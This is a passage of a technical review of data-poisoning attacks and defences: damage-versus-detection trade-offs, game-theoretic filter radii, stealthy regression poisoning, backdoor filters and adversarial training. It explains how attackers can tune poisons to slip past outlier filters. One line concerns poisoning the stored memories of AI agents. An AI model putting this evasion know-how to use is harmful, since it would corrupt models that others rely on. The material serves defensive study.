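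With ε = 3/255, a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet was 72% accurate with or without the attack. The attack reduced the smallest change needed to make the model err, as measured by one standard evasion method, from 0.28% of the image's magnitude to 0.09%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 76% for ResNet-18 and from 89% to 75% for VGG16, an older network design. He and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned accuracies as almost the same, which is fair for TinyImageNet but not for VGG16. A victim with no clean copy of the data for comparison might still miss the drop.

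Poisoning reduced accuracy more on perturbed test images than on unmodified ones, where the poisoned VGG16 model scored 14 points lower than the clean model. When the researchers added random Gaussian noise to the test images, the clean model scored 80% and the poisoned one 45%, a gap of 35 points. Under a one-step evasion attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, the clean model scored 65% and the poisoned one 14%.

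Lower clean accuracy is again a side effect here, so the claim about budgets has two separate premises. The results are mixed for the first, that a larger budget strengthens the attack. Raising ε from 3/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for all three networks tested. It also made two of them more fragile, with accuracy under the one-step attack falling from 24% to 18% for ResNet-18 and from 29% to 16% for ResNet-50. For VGG16, accuracy under that attack rose from 14% to 20%, so the larger perturbations made the poisoning both weaker and easier to notice.

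## How an attacker weighs damage against detection

An attacker who expects the victim to remove unusual training examples must accept some loss of damage to get poisoned examples past the filter. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice et al., 2018) found that removing outliers reduced the effect of damage-maximising attacks on linear classifiers. Milder attacks, such as flipping labels, could be harder to detect because their poisoned examples were closer to the genuine ones on average.

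### Just inside the filter

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) measured the trade-off between damage and detection on an artificial dataset with 50 clean points from two classes and one poisoned point. The learner was LASSO, the feature-selection method that Xiao and colleagues had attacked. With no filter, the poisoned point lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. The researchers added a filter that discarded any new point further than a set distance from its nearest neighbour. With distance limits of 1, 3 and 5, accuracy fell only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%.

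The filter removes a poison outside the cut-off, so the attack has no effect, but a poison inside the cut-off does as much damage as it would with no filter. Damage generally grows with distance, so the attacker does best to place the poison just inside the cut-off. In this test the growth was very uneven. A cut-off of 5 let the poison go five times as far as a cut-off of 1 but lowered the model's accuracy by only another 0.2 percentage points. Most of the damage in the unfiltered case therefore apparently came from distances above 5.

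An attacker who guesses slightly below the filter's cut-off loses a little damage, but one who guesses slightly above it loses all of it, because the filter removes the poison. Suppose damage is proportional to distance, and the attacker knows only that the cut-off is somewhere between 2 and 6, with every value equally likely. A poison at distance d gets through with probability (6 − d)/4, so the expected damage is d(6 − d)/4. The best distance is 3, where the poison gets through 75% of the time and the expected damage is 2.25. An attacker who always knew the cut-off would average 4. Uncertainty about the filter therefore reduces the expected damage by almost half, which is one argument for randomised filters.

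Frederickson and colleagues also mixed two poisons with 40 genuine examples from each of three real datasets, covering spam, credit applications and US Congressional votes. Three of the four outlier detectors ranked the original attack's poisons as the most unusual examples in every dataset. When the attacker stayed within a distance of 1, the poisons usually ranked lower, and many would probably have escaped detection.

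### Hard limits and soft penalties

Let J be the damage an attack does and Q a measure of how conspicuous its poisons are. An attacker with a hard limit maximises J while keeping Q at or below some value c. An attacker with a soft penalty instead maximises

J − ρQ

where ρ is the amount of damage the attacker would give up to make Q one unit smaller. A perturbation budget ε is a hard limit. So is the distance cut-off of Frederickson and colleagues, which they write as a penalty of zero inside the cut-off and infinity outside it. They also considered a penalty that grows with the distance to the poison's k-th nearest neighbour. It changes abruptly whenever a different point becomes the k-th nearest, and the search for a good poison often got stuck, so they left it out of their experiments.

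With either method, the attacker chooses a point on the same curve, which gives the greatest possible damage at each level of Q. A hard limit leads to the point where Q = c, while a penalty leads to a point where making the poisons slightly more conspicuous adds ρ damage per unit of Q. If the greatest damage is √Q, for example, a penalty with ρ = 0.5 leads to Q = 1, the same point as a limit of 1. Lowering ρ to 0.25 raises Q to 4.

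A penalty and a limit can lead to different attacks when damage accelerates as ε grows. In the threshold example, the extra error grew roughly as the square of ε at first. Suppose the damage is ε², Q is ε, and the attacker can't go above 10. Then ε² − ρε is always highest at one end of the range, so the attacker uses the full 10 if ρ is below 10 and does nothing if ρ is above 10. No value of ρ leads to ε = 5, but a limit of 5 does. Partly for this reason, Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, avoid weighted sums when they choose which inputs to attack. They rate each input for chance of success, damage and stealth, and use the lowest of the three weighted ratings.

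Hard limits are convenient when the attacker has to pass several filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks against five filters that each discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error rate considerably against all five. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data (η = 2.9%) raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Existing attacks that ignored filters all failed. As in the tests by Suya and colleagues, handwritten 1s and 7s were much harder to attack than the Enron emails.

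One of the five filters discarded points far from their nearest neighbours, much like the filter in the single-poison test. It fails against a tight group of poisons because each one has the others as neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping poisons this way doesn't have to weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression. If the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class, copies of two distinct poisons, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set could. Whether a filter catches a poison can therefore depend on the other poisons, which a limit on each example's perturbation doesn't account for.

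### Stealthy attacks on regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, developed a penalty for attacks on regression models, which predict a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. Their attacker chooses both the features and the labels of the poisons and maximises

wE − (1 − w)Q

where E is the model's mean squared error on clean data. At w = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at w = 0 only about escaping detection. Dividing by w gives the penalty formula above with ρ = (1 − w)/w, so ρ is 1 at w = 0.5, about 2.3 at w = 0.3 and 9 at w = 0.1.

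The obvious choice for Q would be the poisons' own error under a model trained on clean data, but its minimum lies exactly on the clean regression line. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead shift the clean line up and down by σ, the typical size of its errors, and multiply the poisons' mean squared errors from the two shifted lines. For a single poison at a vertical distance e from the clean line, this is proportional to

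(e² − σ²)²

The risk is zero at a distance of σ from the line, where many genuine points lie. In units of σ⁴, it is 1 on the line, 9 at 2σ and 64 at 3σ. A poisoned point can therefore resemble ordinary noise at no risk, but the risk rises steeply beyond that distance.

E and Q can have very different scales, so w doesn't reflect their relative influence unless both are normalised. If Q were typically 64 times as large as E, setting w to 0.5 would have the same effect as setting it to about 0.015 with equal scales. In an artificial example without normalisation, the poisons were outliers at w = 1 but were already among the clean points at w = 0.6, and lowering w further made little difference. The researchers therefore divide Q by the largest value it reaches in an attack with w = 1, and E by the error that the poisons added so far have caused. With this normalisation, the poisons move gradually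 towards the clean data as w falls.

The main experiments used four datasets, on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The poisoning fraction η ranged from 0 to 45%. The attacker knew the training data and the type of model, but not whether the victim had a defence. With no defence, the test error of linear regression rose with w, so stealthier attacks did less damage.

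### Defences that did worse than none

The researchers then tried three defences. TRIM repeatedly trains on the subset of points that the model fits best. Huber regression gives large errors less influence than squared error does. SEVER discards points that pull the model's parameters in unusual directions. The researchers measured the percentage by which each defence reduced the test error, so a negative figure means that the defence increased it.

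At w = 1, where the poisons were easiest to spot, some defences helped only at low poisoning fractions, such as those below 15%, and raised the error at higher ones. At w = 0.1, most defences did worse than no defence. Huber regression did poorly at several values of w on every dataset except appliances. The pattern was similar for small neural networks trained on the loan and heart disease data.

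TRIM can do harm because it assumes that poisons fit the model worse than genuine points do. In one artificial example, capping the poisons' values was enough to make TRIM discard several genuine points and no poisons. A large number of poisons can also pull the model so far towards them that the genuine points have larger errors. In another example, TRIM began to miss poisons when they reached about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number.

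Two features of the tests make the defences look worse. TRIM and SEVER discarded 40% of the training points regardless of the poisoning fraction. If 5% of the data is poisoned, this removes at least 37% of the clean points, even if the defence catches every poison. At w = 0.1 the poisons did the least damage, so removing them could do little to offset the loss of clean points.

The percentages also don't show which w leaves the victim worst off. Suppose an aggressive attack triples the error and a defence then halves it, while a stealthy attack raises the error by 20% and the defence raises it by another 10%. The final error is 1.5 times the clean one in the first case and 1.32 times in the second, so the aggressive attack does more harm even though the defence works against it. The stealthy attack would still be the better choice if the victim discarded the whole dataset after discovering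 an attack, which is the risk Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have in mind.

Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of how many points to discard. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for each point, and rejects points too many standard deviations from the prediction. Poisons that don't follow the clean pattern make the data look noisier, so the standard deviation grows and BayesClean keeps more of the points that disagree with the distorted model. It improved on most of the other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. At low poisoning fractions and against aggressive attacks, it was only competitive with them. The experiments used a strict cut-off of half a standard deviation. Only about 38% of normally distributed points are that close to their mean, so BayesClean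 may also discard a lot of clean data.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers will often prefer many small changes to a few large ones. Industrial training data may come from thousands of sensors made by a handful of suppliers. Many sensors would then share the same weakness, and an attacker who can compromise one could compromise more with almost no extra effort. In the threshold example, where the damage depended only on the product of the size and number of changes, such an attacker could make each change smaller and do the same damage by making more of them.

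Smaller changes are better for the attacker when they reduce the risk of detection faster than they reduce the damage. Suppose damage is proportional to the size of each change times the number of poisons, and the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each poison and discards everything after finding one. The attacker then does best with about 100 poisons, which all escape notice 37% of the time. If halving the size of each change also halves the chance of noticing it, the best number doubles and the expected damage stays the same. If halving the size cuts that chance to a quarter, the best number is about 400 and the expected damage doubles. Risk probably often falls faster than damage for conspicuous poisons. With the regression penalty above, halving a large deviation cuts Q to about a sixteenth.

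The argument also assumes that the attacker can add more poisons without making the attack easier to detect. An attacker who controls only a few of the websites in a large image collection can't poison more of it. In backdoor attacks, the number of poisons also affects whether a defender can detect the backdoor in the trained model, even if every training image passes inspection. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a dilemma between "over-poisoning", which makes a backdoor hard to remove but easier to detect, and "under-poisoning", which does the reverse. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, their defences countered all six attacks tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. They conclude that an attacker who has to avoid both detection and repair is much less of a threat.

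### Diminishing returns

Even if an attacker goes undetected, each increase in the budget may add less damage than the last. Telikani and Gandomi studied this in contextual bandits, systems that repeatedly choose between options, such as restaurants to recommend, and learn from the results. The attacker alters the features the system receives before it chooses, which distorts both that choice and the system's later learning. The damage is the system's regret, the total reward it loses by not choosing the best options. In the paper's theory, the budget is the total size of all perturbations, but in its experiments, the budget is the number of attacked rounds. The table gives the results for 5,000 rounds on data from Yelp, a review site.

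| Attacked rounds | Regret | Extra regret per added attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | – |
| 100 | 200 | 1.76 |
| 150 | 295 | 1.90 |
| 200 | 393 | 1.96 |
| 250 | 447 | 1.08 |
| 300 | 525 | 1.56 |
| 350 | 645 | 2.40 |
| 400 | 703 | 1.16 |

These totals are weak evidence of diminishing returns. Telikani and Gandomi fit them with the formula 3.25 × B^0.90, where B is the number of attacks, under which doubling the budget multiplies regret by about 1.87. They point to the fall in extra regret per attack from 1.96 to about 1.17, but the largest gain in the table comes between 300 and 350 attacks. The totals also include any regret the system would have built up without an attack, and a straight line that starts at 28 and rises by 1.69 per attack fits them about as well as the formula.

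In another of their experiments, up to 200 well-chosen attacks produced a regret of 673, with a detection rate of 19%. Attacking all 5,000 rounds produced a regret of 721, with a detection rate of 42%. Twenty-five times as many attacks added only 7% to the damage but more than doubled the detection rate. The table gives a regret of 393 for 200 attacks under what appear to be the same settings, so it is safer to compare results only within each experiment.

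Damage and stealth did not always conflict. When the attacker chose rounds only by expected damage and chance of success, regret was 601 and the detection rate was 28%, both worse for the attacker than when it also considered stealth. This is probably because the victim gives suspicious inputs less weight, so a conspicuous poison loses influence even if nobody removes it.

### What a real attacker may not know

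Most of these experiments give the attacker more information than a real one would have. In the tests by Koh and colleagues, the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training procedure. They chose this because a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand less informed ones. Their attacks had to pass all five filters because a real attacker might not know which one to expect. This shows that an attacker can prepare for several known filters at once, but it doesn't show that an attacker can prepare for a completely different kind of filter.

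The attacker's knowledge of the learner also matters, because against some learners, such as the one based on medians, moving poisons further away only makes them easier to detect. Some attackers can work out how the learner behaves by watching it, but someone who poisons a dataset once and never sees the model cannot. In the bandit experiments, the attacker never saw the system's rewards and estimated them from the system's choices. Regret was 673, compared with 628 when the attacker knew the true rewards, a difference within the range of chance.

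Attackers may also misjudge the consequences of discovery. Frederickson and colleagues treat a detected poison as having no effect, which leaves the attacker no worse off. The consequences are more serious in Lukas and Kerschbaum, where people may examine the model closely, retrain it or discard it. An attacker could also lose access to the data source. In the earlier example with a cut-off between 2 and 6, suppose discovery harms the attacker as much as losing 2 units of damage. The best distance then falls from 3 to 2, where no possible cut-off would catch the poison.

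## How a defender chooses a filter radius

In many filters, the defender finds the centre of each class and discards every training example further from its class centre than a chosen distance, the filter radius r. A large radius lets in poisons far from the centre, where they do the most damage, while a small radius discards good examples that are unusual, and the model may have few others like them to learn from.

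The threshold example can quantify both errors. The classes again have means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10% of the training points labelled positive are poisons. The defender knows the true centre of the positive class and discards points labelled positive that are more than r away from it. The attacker knows r and places every poison at exactly that distance, on the side facing the negative class.

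| Filter radius r | Clean positives discarded | Poisons' share of remaining positives | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 14.0% | 0.035 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 10.4% | 0.052 |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.006% | 10.0% | 0.100 |
| 3 | almost none | 10.0% | 0.150 |

Narrowing the filter radius from 1.5 to 1 removes about 4% of the clean positives and cuts the shift by about a third. Narrowing it again to 0.5 also cuts the shift by a third, but removes another 27% of the clean positives. Discarding clean points also makes the poisons a larger share of the remaining data. Without that effect, a radius of 0.5 would limit the shift to 0.025.

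Any radius below 3 protects the earlier target at −0.15, and a radius just below 3 removes almost no clean data. A radius of 1.5 still exposes the 0.9% of negatives between −0.075 and 0, and a radius of 1 reduces this to 0.6%. The filter removes little clean data here because normally distributed data has few distant points. Real data often has many more, which makes the radius harder to choose.

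### Why a fixed radius is unstable

If the attacker responds to the filter and the defender responds to the attacker, the best radius keeps changing. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed this as a game. Let E(d) be the damage from one poison at distance d from the centre, and Γ(r) the damage from discarding genuine data with a filter of radius r. The attacker chooses the distances, the defender chooses r, and neither sees the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is

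U = Γ(r) + the sum of E(d) over all poisons with d ≤ r

and the defender's payoff is −U.

An attacker who knows the filter radius puts every poison right at the filter's edge. The defender's best response is to shrink the radius slightly, which removes all the poisons. The attacker then moves the poisons inward, the defender shrinks the radius again, and this repeats. Eventually the poisons are so close to the centre that losing the good data around them would do more harm than leaving them in. The narrow filter is then useless, so the defender does best to widen it as far as possible. The attacker moves the poisons far out, and the cycle starts again.

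An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. With fixed choices, an equilibrium exists only if poisons stop doing damage at exactly the distance where tightening the filter stops being worthwhile. Ou and Samavi considered this very rare. However, in a thesis extending that work, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Ou (2020) found an example on handwritten 1s and 7s with a filter that measures distance differently. Once that filter removed 30% of the data, the attacker gained almost nothing.

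An equilibrium always exists in this game if both sides may choose at random. The defender's probabilities then have to make

E(d) × (probability that r is at least d)

the same at every radius the defender uses. If poisons at one of these radii gave the attacker a lower return than the others, the attacker would never place any there. The defender could then widen that filter a little and keep more good data at no risk.

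Suppose the defender in the threshold example uses only the radii 1 and 1.5, and damage is the threshold shift, roughly 0.05 for poisons at distance 1 and 0.075 at 1.5. Poisons at distance 1 always get through, but those at 1.5 get through only when the defender picks the wider filter. Both distances produce the same average shift if the defender picks that filter with probability 0.05/0.075, or two thirds. That average is 0.05, the same as with a fixed radius of 1, but the defender discards an average of only 1.7% of the clean positives instead of 4.6%.

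The averages don't show how much the shift varies between training runs. If the poisons are at 1.5, the shift is 0.075 two thirds of the time and zero otherwise. A defender who retrains every day can rely on the average, but one who trains a single model might prefer the certainty of a fixed filter.

### The Spambase experiment

Ou and Samavi tested random radii on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with a support vector machine as the learner. The attacker controlled η = 20% of the training data and placed the poisons at the edge of a filter. The table compares their results with Ou's result for the best fixed filter. Radii are given as the share of the data that the filter removes.

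| Filter | Data removed | Probability | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed radius | 20% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Two random radii | 5.8% or 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Three random radii | 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3% | about a third each | 86.1% |

Using four or five radii made little further difference. The gain over the best fixed filter is 1.3 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,381 test emails. Part of that gain could come from an uneven comparison. The algorithm for random radii could choose any value, but the best fixed filters in the thesis all remove a multiple of 10% of the data, which suggests that Ou tried only those settings.

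The reported probabilities don't quite fit the theory. With two radii, the equalising condition implies that a poison at the edge of the widest filter does 1.95 times as much damage as one at the edge of the narrowest. With three radii, it implies 3 times as much, although the widest and narrowest filters are almost the same as before. No smooth damage curve would give both figures, so at least one of the two strategies only roughly approximates the equilibrium.

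In further tests, Ou gave the defender a clean initial dataset and filtered only the data that arrived later. The defender could then discard all the new data and keep the old model's accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show the harm of discarding genuine data. Ou therefore subtracted 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for every 1% of genuine data discarded. On Spambase, random radii gave 82.7% accuracy and discarded 0.9% of the genuine data, while the best fixed radius gave 83.5% and discarded 8.7%. Random radii score higher only if the penalty is more than about 0.1 points for each 1% discarded.

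Changing how the filter measures distance helped more than randomizing its radius. After the deduction for discarded data, random radii raised the Spambase score from 81.8% to 82.6%. Replacing the sphere around each class centre with an ellipsoid, which is stricter in directions where the data vary little, raised the score to 86.2% with a fixed cut-off. Another filter discarded new examples on which a model trained on the clean data had a high loss. It made the attack's effect insignificant while removing 9% of the genuine emails, and its best cut-off was also fixed.

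### Questionable assumptions

The game is zero-sum, so any harm to the defender, including from discarding good data, counts as a gain for the attacker. This assumption is reasonable for an indiscriminate attack, but an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor gains nothing when the filter removes genuine examples, and may lose if the model becomes too inaccurate to deploy. Ou accepts that the game may not be zero-sum when the defender has to guess the attacker's goal.

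In reality, the attacker moves first and the defender filters afterwards. Ou argues that simultaneous choice is still a fair model because the defender can't tell where the poisoned points are and the attacker can't foresee the radius. If the defender chooses the radius at random, the attacker gains nothing by knowing the probabilities, since every radius in use gives the same return. The assumption matters more if the defender uses a fixed radius that the attacker can find out, such as the default in published software.

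*MEMSAD* (2026) studies that situation for attacks on the stored memories that AI agents consult. The defender commits to a detection threshold, and the attacker then responds. The game has an equilibrium with a single threshold because the defender can't readjust after seeing the response. This doesn't contradict Ou and Samavi, whose cycle requires that both sides can revise their choices.

When data arrives in rounds, the defender and the attacker can both adjust their choices. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, model this as a game that is not zero-sum, because only the defender loses when good data is trimmed. In a single round, the defender trims heavily and the attacker poisons aggressively, although both would do better with milder choices. Over many rounds, the defender can trim lightly as long as the data looks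 acceptable and tighten the filter when it doesn't. This strategy did better than fixed cut-offs in almost all of their clustering experiments, but the simulated attacker followed a set rule that responded to the defender's restraint, and real attackers might not respond that way.

The defender also has to know the damage curves E and Γ. Ou and Samavi estimated them from the accuracy of the same model under fixed filters, and Ou suggests that defenders attack their own models to get these estimates, which are then only as good as the attack used. The defender must also guess how many poisons there are, which can completely change which radius is best. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, not filtering worked best when poisons were few and worst when they made up 20–50% of the data.

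### When attacking and defending cost something

Ou and Samavi's game has no penalty for poisoning, so the attacker has no reason to limit it. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) penalise each side for acting. Their classifier is meant to detect falsified messages among those that vehicles broadcast about their position and speed. The vehicles train it by federated learning, in which each trains on its own data and shares only its model.

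The attacker controls some of the vehicles and alters 10% of their genuine messages, replacing the most informative features with extreme values typical of falsified messages and leaving the labels unchanged. The classifier then tends to accept falsified messages with these values. The defence looks for messages labelled genuine that resemble falsified ones, relabels the most suspicious and may discard others.

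The attack succeeds at rate p without the defence and at a lower rate q with it. The attacker's payoff is the success rate minus the cost of attacking, a. The defender's loss is the success rate plus the cost of defending, c. The outcome depends on how a and c compare with p and q.

| Cost of attacking, a | Cost of defending, c | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below q | Below p − q | Attack and defend |
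| Below p | Above p − q | Attack, don't defend |
| Above p | Any | Neither |
| Between q and p | Below p − q | Both choose at random |

In the last case, attacking is worthwhile only if the defender does nothing, and defending is worthwhile only if an attack is likely enough. The attacker attacks with probability c/(p − q), and the defender defends with probability (p − a)/(p − q). For example, if p = 0.8, q = 0.2, a = 0.5 and c = 0.15, the attacker attacks 25% of the time and the defender defends 50% of the time. Halving c, the loss from defending, would halve how often the attacker attacks without changing how often the defender defends.

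This game more realistically models attackers who may decide that poisoning isn't worth the effort. But it treats both attack and defence as yes-or-no choices, so the defender can't use it to decide how strict the filter should be. It also leaves clean accuracy out of the payoffs. Sagduyu and colleagues justify this by noting that accuracy was about the same with and without the defence, which would not be true of a very narrow filter.

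### Finding larger perturbations

A distance filter catches large changes more easily than small ones if it measures distance in the features the attacker changed. With images, the budget usually limits pixel changes, while the filter measures distance between representations. Han and colleagues tested several filters on poisoned CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, 16 and 22 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

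Their own filter, SAGE, compares each image with a few examples that an expert has already checked. The default set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different image collection computes the representations used in the comparison. SAGE scores each image by the share of poisons among the checked examples, giving more weight to those most similar to the image, and discards images that score 0.5 or more.

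Deep k-NN, an older filter, needs no checked examples. It discards an image if its label differs from the most common label among the images with the nearest representations. Each test used 500 poisons (η = 1%), and the table gives averages over 20 poisoned datasets.

| Attack | ε | Success with no defence | Poisons found by SAGE | Images SAGE discarded | Poisons found by Deep k-NN | Images Deep k-NN discarded |
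|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 15% | 490 | 995 | 34 | 221 |
| | 16 | 25% | 497 | 769 | 85 | 273 |
| | 22 | 35% | 496 | 831 | 115 | 303 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 100% | 500 | 847 | 65 | 252 |
| | 16 | 100% | 496 | 832 | 176 | 363 |
| | 22 | 95% | 500 | 858 | 219 | 406 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 75% | 482 | 844 | 19 | 205 |
| | 16 | 95% | 480 | 897 | 39 | 225 |
| | 22 | 100% | 496 | 827 | 56 | 242 |

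Deep k-NN caught more poisons when perturbations were larger, with roughly three times as many caught at ε = 22 as at ε = 8 for each of the three attacks. This is probably because a larger change moves an image's representation further into another class, where its label no longer matches its neighbours'. SAGE found nearly every poison at all three sizes, so it had little room to improve. EPIC, which discards images whose effect on training is unlike any other image's, showed no consistent trend with perturbation size.

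In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between strength and visibility in models that match images with text. They weakened five attacks without changing the number of poisons, and the poisons became harder to tell from clean data. But they varied overall attack strength, which is not the same as varying ε.

Against SAGE, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. SAGE discarded at most about 1% of the clean images. At ε = 16, gradient matching had a 5% success rate against both SAGE and EPIC, but EPIC discarded about 20,200 of the 50,000 images, while SAGE discarded 897. Only about 60 of the images EPIC discarded were poisons.

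The accuracy figures for gradient matching are harder to interpret. Models trained after SAGE were about 5 percentage points less accurate than the undefended ones, but so were models trained after Deep k-NN, which had discarded fewer than 250 images. Losing 0.5% of the data is unlikely to reduce accuracy that much. It seems more likely that the researchers trained the defended and undefended models differently, which could also explain part of the fall in attack success.

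SAGE's results depend on the checked examples. When the researchers picked the clean ones at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE discarded several times as many good images. It also needs at least a few confirmed poisons, and human inspectors often miss poisons. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who adapts to it, for example by making the poisons less alike, though this would probably weaken each poison.

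### Discarding too much

In the same study, stopping backdoor attacks with a defence called FLARE greatly reduced accuracy. FLARE divides the training images into two groups based on unusual activity in the network's layers and discards the more tightly clustered group. The table compares it with SAGE on four clean-label backdoors, each with η = 1%.

| Attack | Success: no defence | Success: SAGE | Success: FLARE | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: SAGE | Accuracy: FLARE |
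|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 95.2% | 92.8% | 53.6% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 7.0% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 55.1% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 10.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 49.4% |

Han and colleagues attribute FLARE's low accuracy, below 50% on two of the attacks, to the amount of data it discarded. The low attack success rates under FLARE are also weaker evidence for the defense than they seem, because a model that guessed at random among ten classes would put only 10% of triggered images in the attacker's class.

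FLARE did much better in its own paper, *FLARE* (2024), where it found at least 80% of the poisons in every CIFAR-10 attack, and usually nearly all of them, while discarding less than 0.3% of the clean images. Those tests used a poisoning fraction of 10%, and the poisons may form a less distinct group at 1%. The difference in poisoning fraction can't be the whole explanation, since FLARE also discarded almost nothing from CIFAR-10 when there were no poisons.

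The paper's results show how abruptly such a filter can fail. One of FLARE's settings determines when it treats the clean images as a single group. Raising this setting from 0.03 to 0.04 made no difference for four of five attacks, but for the fifth, the share of clean images discarded jumped from zero to 34%. At 0.05, FLARE discarded 41% of clean images under another attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell in advance which settings are safe.

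A defender who discards a fixed share of the data knows how much will be removed, but some poisons will remain if there are more of them than the share allows. TraceGuard ranks examples by several signs of poisoning and sets the cut-off where the rankings diverge. When poisons made up 20% of the data in one attack, removing a fixed 5% left the attack with a success rate of 97.6%, compared with 4.0% for the adaptive cut-off. Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples.

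An adaptive cut-off can't help if the filter ranks the poisons wrongly. Against the attack just mentioned, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four poisoning fractions tested below 5%. Li and colleagues also ran it on datasets with no poisons, where it discarded 5–10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several.

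## What robust training and certificates cost in accuracy

A defender can also keep all the training data and make the training procedure resistant to altered examples. The defender has to assume an attack budget, because no procedure can resist unlimited changes to an unlimited number of examples. If the assumed budget is too small, the defender has no protection against larger attacks, but assuming a large one usually lowers accuracy, even if nobody attacks.

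### Adversarial training

The best-known robust method, adversarial training, comes from research on evasion. At each step, it replaces every training example with the nearby version on which the current model performs worst, and trains on that version. The defence radius is the distance it searches around each example. The finished model can't rely on faint patterns that a change of that size would erase.

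Adversarial training restores much of the accuracy lost to unlearnable examples. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered by the original error-minimising method. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 22.7%, and adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 gave 83.7%, a gain of 61 percentage points. When the training images were unaltered, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 12 points, from 94.2% to 82.2%.

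Tao and colleagues then designed a poisoning attack on adversarial training itself, which they call a stability attack. It alters every training image (η = 100%) by at most ε = 8/255. Like the attack in *Deferred Poisoning*, it is meant to produce a model that evasion attacks can easily fool.

A simple model shows how poisoning can undo the effect of adversarial training. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and many weak features, which average +γ and −γ for some small γ. The weak features help on clean data, but an evasion attack that shifts each of them by 2γ can reverse the signs of their averages. Adversarial training with a radius of 2γ therefore gives them no weight. If a poisoner shifts every training feature by 2γ in the direction of its correct class, the weak features average 3γ in the positive class, and still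 average γ after the worst change within the defence radius. Adversarial training then gives them weight again, and Tao and colleagues proved that it produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data.

With γ = 0.05, 1,200 weak features and a standard deviation of 1/3, that classifier is almost always right on clean inputs but is right only about 0.1% of the time under an evasion attack of size 0.1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 99.9% of the time on clean inputs and 99.7% of the time under the same attack.

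In this model, the defence radius must be at least ε + γ to cancel the weak features. A radius of 2ε is enough for any data, because the poisoner moves a training image by at most ε and an evasion attack moves the original by at most ε, so the two results are at most 2ε apart. Training at that radius therefore covers every input that needs protection, but the guarantee is only as good as the loss that training can reach.

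On CIFAR-10, a radius of 14/255 worked best against the attack. The last column of the table gives accuracy under a strong evasion attack of size 8/255.

| Training images | Defence radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

The attack raised clean accuracy by 6 points, so a defender who monitored only that figure would think training had gone well. Enlarging the radius then brought clean accuracy to 8 points below the poisoned model's, but only about 2 points below that of the usual training on clean images. Tao and colleagues found the best radius by testing several on clean images. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's ε, or has no clean images to test on, would have to guess the radius.

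### Training on simulated poisons

A 2021 variant targets poisoning instead of evasion. It creates poisons in each training batch and teaches the model to classify correctly despite them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested it at three strengths against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with η = 1%.

| Defence strength | Attack success, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Attack success, ε = 16/255 | Clean accuracy |
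|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 90% | 92.0% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 91.5% | 35% | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 90.7% | 10% | 90.6% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 88.0% | 0% | 88.0% |

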